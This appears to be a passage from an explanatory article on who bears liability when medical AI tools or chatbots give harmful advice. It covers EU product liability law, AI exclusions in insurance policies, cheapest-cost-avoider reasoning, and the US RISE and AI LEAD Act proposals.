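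The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. If the patient with lung cancer presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the software was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

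It is less clear how the directive applies to a chatbot's advice, because its preamble says that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a toxic reaction. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, the CJEU held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also just information. The better view is that a newspaper only carries the advice, while the software produces it, so a tendency to produce dangerous answers is a fault in the product itself. The CJEU has not ruled on this.

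Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help an investor who followed a chatbot's bad advice. It also leaves claims against doctors and hospitals to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove. If a patient showed that a hospital had breached a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI's error. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

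### What insurance covers

A doctor's malpractice insurance normally covers negligent treatment, and many policies don't mention AI. The doctor in the lung example would therefore probably be covered, unless the policy excludes AI or the insurer argues that the software made the error, not the doctor. ArentFox Schiff advises healthcare organisations to confirm that their policies cover AI-related claims and to negotiate compensation from suppliers for AI errors.

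Commercial insurers have become more cautious about AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers businesses when they injure people or damage property. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which would apply to almost any claim connected with AI.

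These exclusions affect patients as well as companies. If a court orders a small developer to pay a patient $500,000, but the developer has no insurance and only $50,000, the patient may recover a tenth of the award. The patient then has more reason to sue the doctor, whose insurer can pay, even if the developer was mostly at fault.

Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than expected. The US health company Doctronic, whose AI the state of Utah allows to renew some prescriptions, has malpractice cover for the AI itself.

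### Dividing the loss by who controls the risk

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the lung example, that was probably the developer, which could have changed the software once so that every summary included recommended follow-ups. The clinic could have compared a sample of summaries with the full records. The doctor could have reliably avoided the mistake only by opening every patient's records every day.

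| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The software often drops follow-up recommendations | The developer |
| The developer disclosed this weakness, but the clinic told doctors to rely on the summaries | The clinic |
| The summary mentioned the shadow, and the doctor ignored it | The doctor |
| A chatbot asked about earlier scans, and the user hid them | The user |

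Two US Senate bills would assign liability differently. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their AI with clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would let people sue developers under federal product liability rules and would limit the use of contracts to avoid liability.

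The RISE Act's one good idea is disclosure, because a doctor can't guard against a weakness that the developer has not disclosed. But the Act would place most of the remaining loss on professionals, who often can't change the software or choose not to use it. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn of this result in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. The Act also assumes that professionals will catch the software's errors if they know it can make them, but many of the physicians who had trained in AI did not. The AI LEAD Act puts more pressure on developers, who can fix an error for every user. Its weakness is that a developer can't control how a hospital uses its product, or how little time the hospital gives doctors.

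*Designed to Cross* proposes giving developers of legal AI some protection from lawsuits if an independent body certifies that their systems refuse certain requests, keep records and warn users about what the systems don't know, such as a court's local rules. Certification could help small developers get insurance. But it could also protect the developer of a product that passed an old test and still causes harm, so any protection should end if the developer learns of a serious fault and doesn't fix it.

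All of these schemes are hard on patients if they have to work out who controlled the risk, because they know the least about how the software failed. A fairer arrangement would let the patient with lung cancer recover the full award from the clinic after proving that the clinic, its doctor or its software was at fault. The clinic, which has the records and the insurance, could then recover the developer's share. Legislators would need to stop contracts from capping that share at a small fee, or developers would have little reason to fix the software.

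When no clinic is involved, the developer controls most of the risk. But if developers had to pay for every wrong answer, they might refuse all health questions, including those from people who can't afford a doctor. A rule based on defects is more reasonable. It would hold a developer liable for a chatbot that told someone to hide a change of medicine from their doctor, but not for every missed diagnosis that a careful doctor could also have missed.
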